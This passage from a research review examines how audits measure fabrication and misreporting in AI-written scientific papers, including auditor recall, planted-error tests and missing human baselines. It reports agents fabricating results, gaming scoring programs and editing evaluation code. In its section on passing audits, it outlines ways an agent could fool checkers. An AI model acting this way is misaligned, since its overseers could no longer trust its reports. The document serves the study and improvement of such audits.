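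Each of these rates can be correct by its own definition. Suppose the film-review paper reports 20 results correctly but says training took 400 rounds when the logs show 320. FabScore would find no fabrication, because it doesn't count settings as claims. The judge in *Into the Unknown* could fail the whole paper, and *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* would count it as a paper with a mismatch.

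A fabrication rate depends as much on whether it counts claims or papers as on how it defines fabrication. FARS's 30 papers contain 1,352 claims. About five of those claims were fabricated by FabScore's definition, but they were spread over three papers, so the rate is 0.4% for claims and 10% for papers.

Excluded cases can change a rate even more. Shen and colleagues audited AutoSOTA and found 28 inconsistent folders among the 96 they could check. The rate would fall from 29% to 15% if none of the 92 excluded folders had a mismatch, and rise to 64% if all of them did.

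The systems also differ in age and in the work they did. Claude Opus 5 failed the integrity check on all 15 papers in *Into the Unknown*, and its successor, Opus 5.5, failed on 11. The 99.7% in *RIDAR* includes misconduct during the research as well as in the write-up, so it is not a rate of false papers, although misreported work and inflated contributions made up 58% of the violations.

### How many faults do the auditors miss?

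Most audits measure precision but not recall, so nobody knows how many faults they miss. If both are known, a reported rate can be corrected:

true rate ≈ reported rate × precision / recall

FabScore had a precision of 98.6% and, on the assumptions described earlier, a recall of at most about 53%. Zhao and colleagues report that 21.2% of claims overall were fabricated. With that precision and recall, the true rate would be at least 40%, assuming the 30 papers the experts checked are typical of all 144.

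*RIDAR* is unusual in measuring its system's recall. Seventeen AI researchers annotated the violations in 60 runs, which averaged about 800 steps each. The system found 83.3% of these violations, with a precision of 87.1%. Missed violations and false positives nearly cancel out, so correcting for both would raise the average only from 13.2 to 13.8 violations per run. But this calculation leaves out any violation that both the researchers and the system missed.

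People may undercount mismatches even when they inspect a paper carefully. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) planted errors in a paper based on one of their agent's runs and gave eight reviewers an hour each to find them. Four reviewers had only the paper and the code. Together they reported 21 problems, only one of which matched a planted error. The other four also had an AI audit agent that could search the full record of the research, and they found an average of 3.5 planted errors each. The groups were tiny, and the researchers were testing their own tool.

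Planted errors can test an auditor because the evaluator knows which claims are wrong. In another test, Queen and colleagues took 50 claims from each of three research systems, all classifying variable stars, and altered 25 of each 50 to make the results look better. An AI auditor with DiscoveryAgent's records found the altered claims with an F1 score of 0.965. With only the report, it scored 0.268, so it must have missed most of them. Marking all 50 claims as false would have scored 0.67.

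The auditors did worse on the other two systems, whose records were harder to search. Only three of six auditors noticed that a report had raised a data-coverage figure from 44.3% to 58.7%. All three auditors who could have caught a deleted warning missed it. The warning said that the agent had used the same validation data to choose its model and to evaluate it. Evidence of this reuse was in the files but scattered across separate experiments. An audit's recall therefore depends partly on how well the agent organised its files, so a low mismatch rate can result from untidy records.

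### Are papers by people any better?

None of the audits in the table checked human-written papers in the same way, so we can't tell how much of the mismatch rate is specific to AI. People make reporting errors too, as the statcheck results from psychology show.

Several studies come close to a human baseline without providing one:

- Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026), in *SciCoQA*, collected disagreements between published papers and their code from reported issues and reproducibility studies. Because the collection starts from known problems, it can't show how common they are. It also leaves out mismatched settings such as learning rates, which some audits of AI-written papers count.
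- Salunkhe and colleagues cite an effort that reproduced 162 of 255 machine-learning papers without using the original code. A failure to reproduce a result may have many causes besides misreporting.
- Hossain, Mokarrama and Alhoori, in *Quantifying Contextual Hallucinations in NLP Research Papers*, used language models to compare paragraphs with abstracts in 1,994 conference papers from 2020 to 2024. Inconsistent papers became more common after 2022, but the study looked only at text. One flagged paragraph was also enough to make a paper inconsistent. If 5% of sound paragraphs caused a false alarm, 60% of sound papers with 18 paragraphs would be flagged.

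Auditors could make a better comparison by using FabScore or a specialised detector such as *Dude* (2026) to check NeurIPS 2025 papers, and AI-written papers on similar topics, against their code. Salunkhe and colleagues found released code for about 77% of the 687 NeurIPS 2025 papers whose materials they verified. For a fair test, auditors would have to ignore the AI agents' logs, because few human researchers publish theirs.

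Independent replication is also rare. The regrading by Alfaqeeh and colleagues is the clearest example, and it covered only 30 papers. The developers of ScientistOne, Xcientist and *RIDAR* all ran their own audits. FabScore offers a partial check on *MLR-Bench*. It found fabrication in 50% of 30 papers by the same research system, while the benchmark's developers found it in 80% of the ten experiments they examined. The definitions differ, and with only ten experiments, the margin of error on the 80% runs from about 44% to 97%.

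### Can agents learn to pass an audit?

Zhao and colleagues suggest using fabrication rates as a training signal to teach agents not to fabricate. An agent could lower its rate by reporting honestly, but also by withholding code, because FabScore does not count claims without code as fabricated. Rewarding the share of verified claims would remove that incentive, but it might teach agents to run small, easy experiments and report few numbers.

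Alfaqeeh and colleagues' checker accepts result files without testing whether a program produced them. An agent could type an invented accuracy into a file under a name that closely matches the sentence in its paper, and the checker would probably certify the number.

If the judge is inconsistent, an agent can also get a faulty paper passed by resubmitting it. If the paper had a 20% chance of passing each time, it would have a 67% chance of passing within five attempts.

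These are possibilities, and no audit in the table tested agents that had been trained to pass it. But agents do exploit other graders. In tasks where agents had to improve a score, Siow and colleagues left the test files accessible but told the agents not to use them to develop their methods. Agents exploited test cases or gamed the scoring program in 48% of runs on these tasks, and in 88% of runs on the tasks from MLE-Bench, a collection of machine-learning competitions. Kirgis and colleagues list cases in which agents changed the evaluation code to report success, or copied a figure's values from a text file instead of running the script that should have produced them.

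Most of the agents in *Into the Unknown* knew the rules but did not pass. Feedback during the work seems to help more. Siow and colleagues had three agents each repeat the same 20 tasks while an auditor pointed out violations as they happened. Across these 60 runs, the average number of violations left at the end fell from 14.9 to 9.4.

Some of that drop may be gaming, because the auditor that gave the feedback and the one that counted the remaining violations used the same model and audit questions. An agent could have learned to satisfy those questions without fixing the underlying problem. But much of the reduction was in invented and misrepresented citations, errors an agent can fix by looking up the source. An auditor using a different model and different questions could test how much of the improvement is real.

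Salunkhe and colleagues make their audit harder to fool by treating the agent's final report as a set of unverified claims. Their auditor traces each reported number to the run that produced it and, when the evidence is unclear, recalculates it from the saved outputs. A number copied from the original paper or typed into the code reduces the score to zero. But the auditor does not repeat the experiment, so an agent that convincingly faked the saved outputs might still pass.
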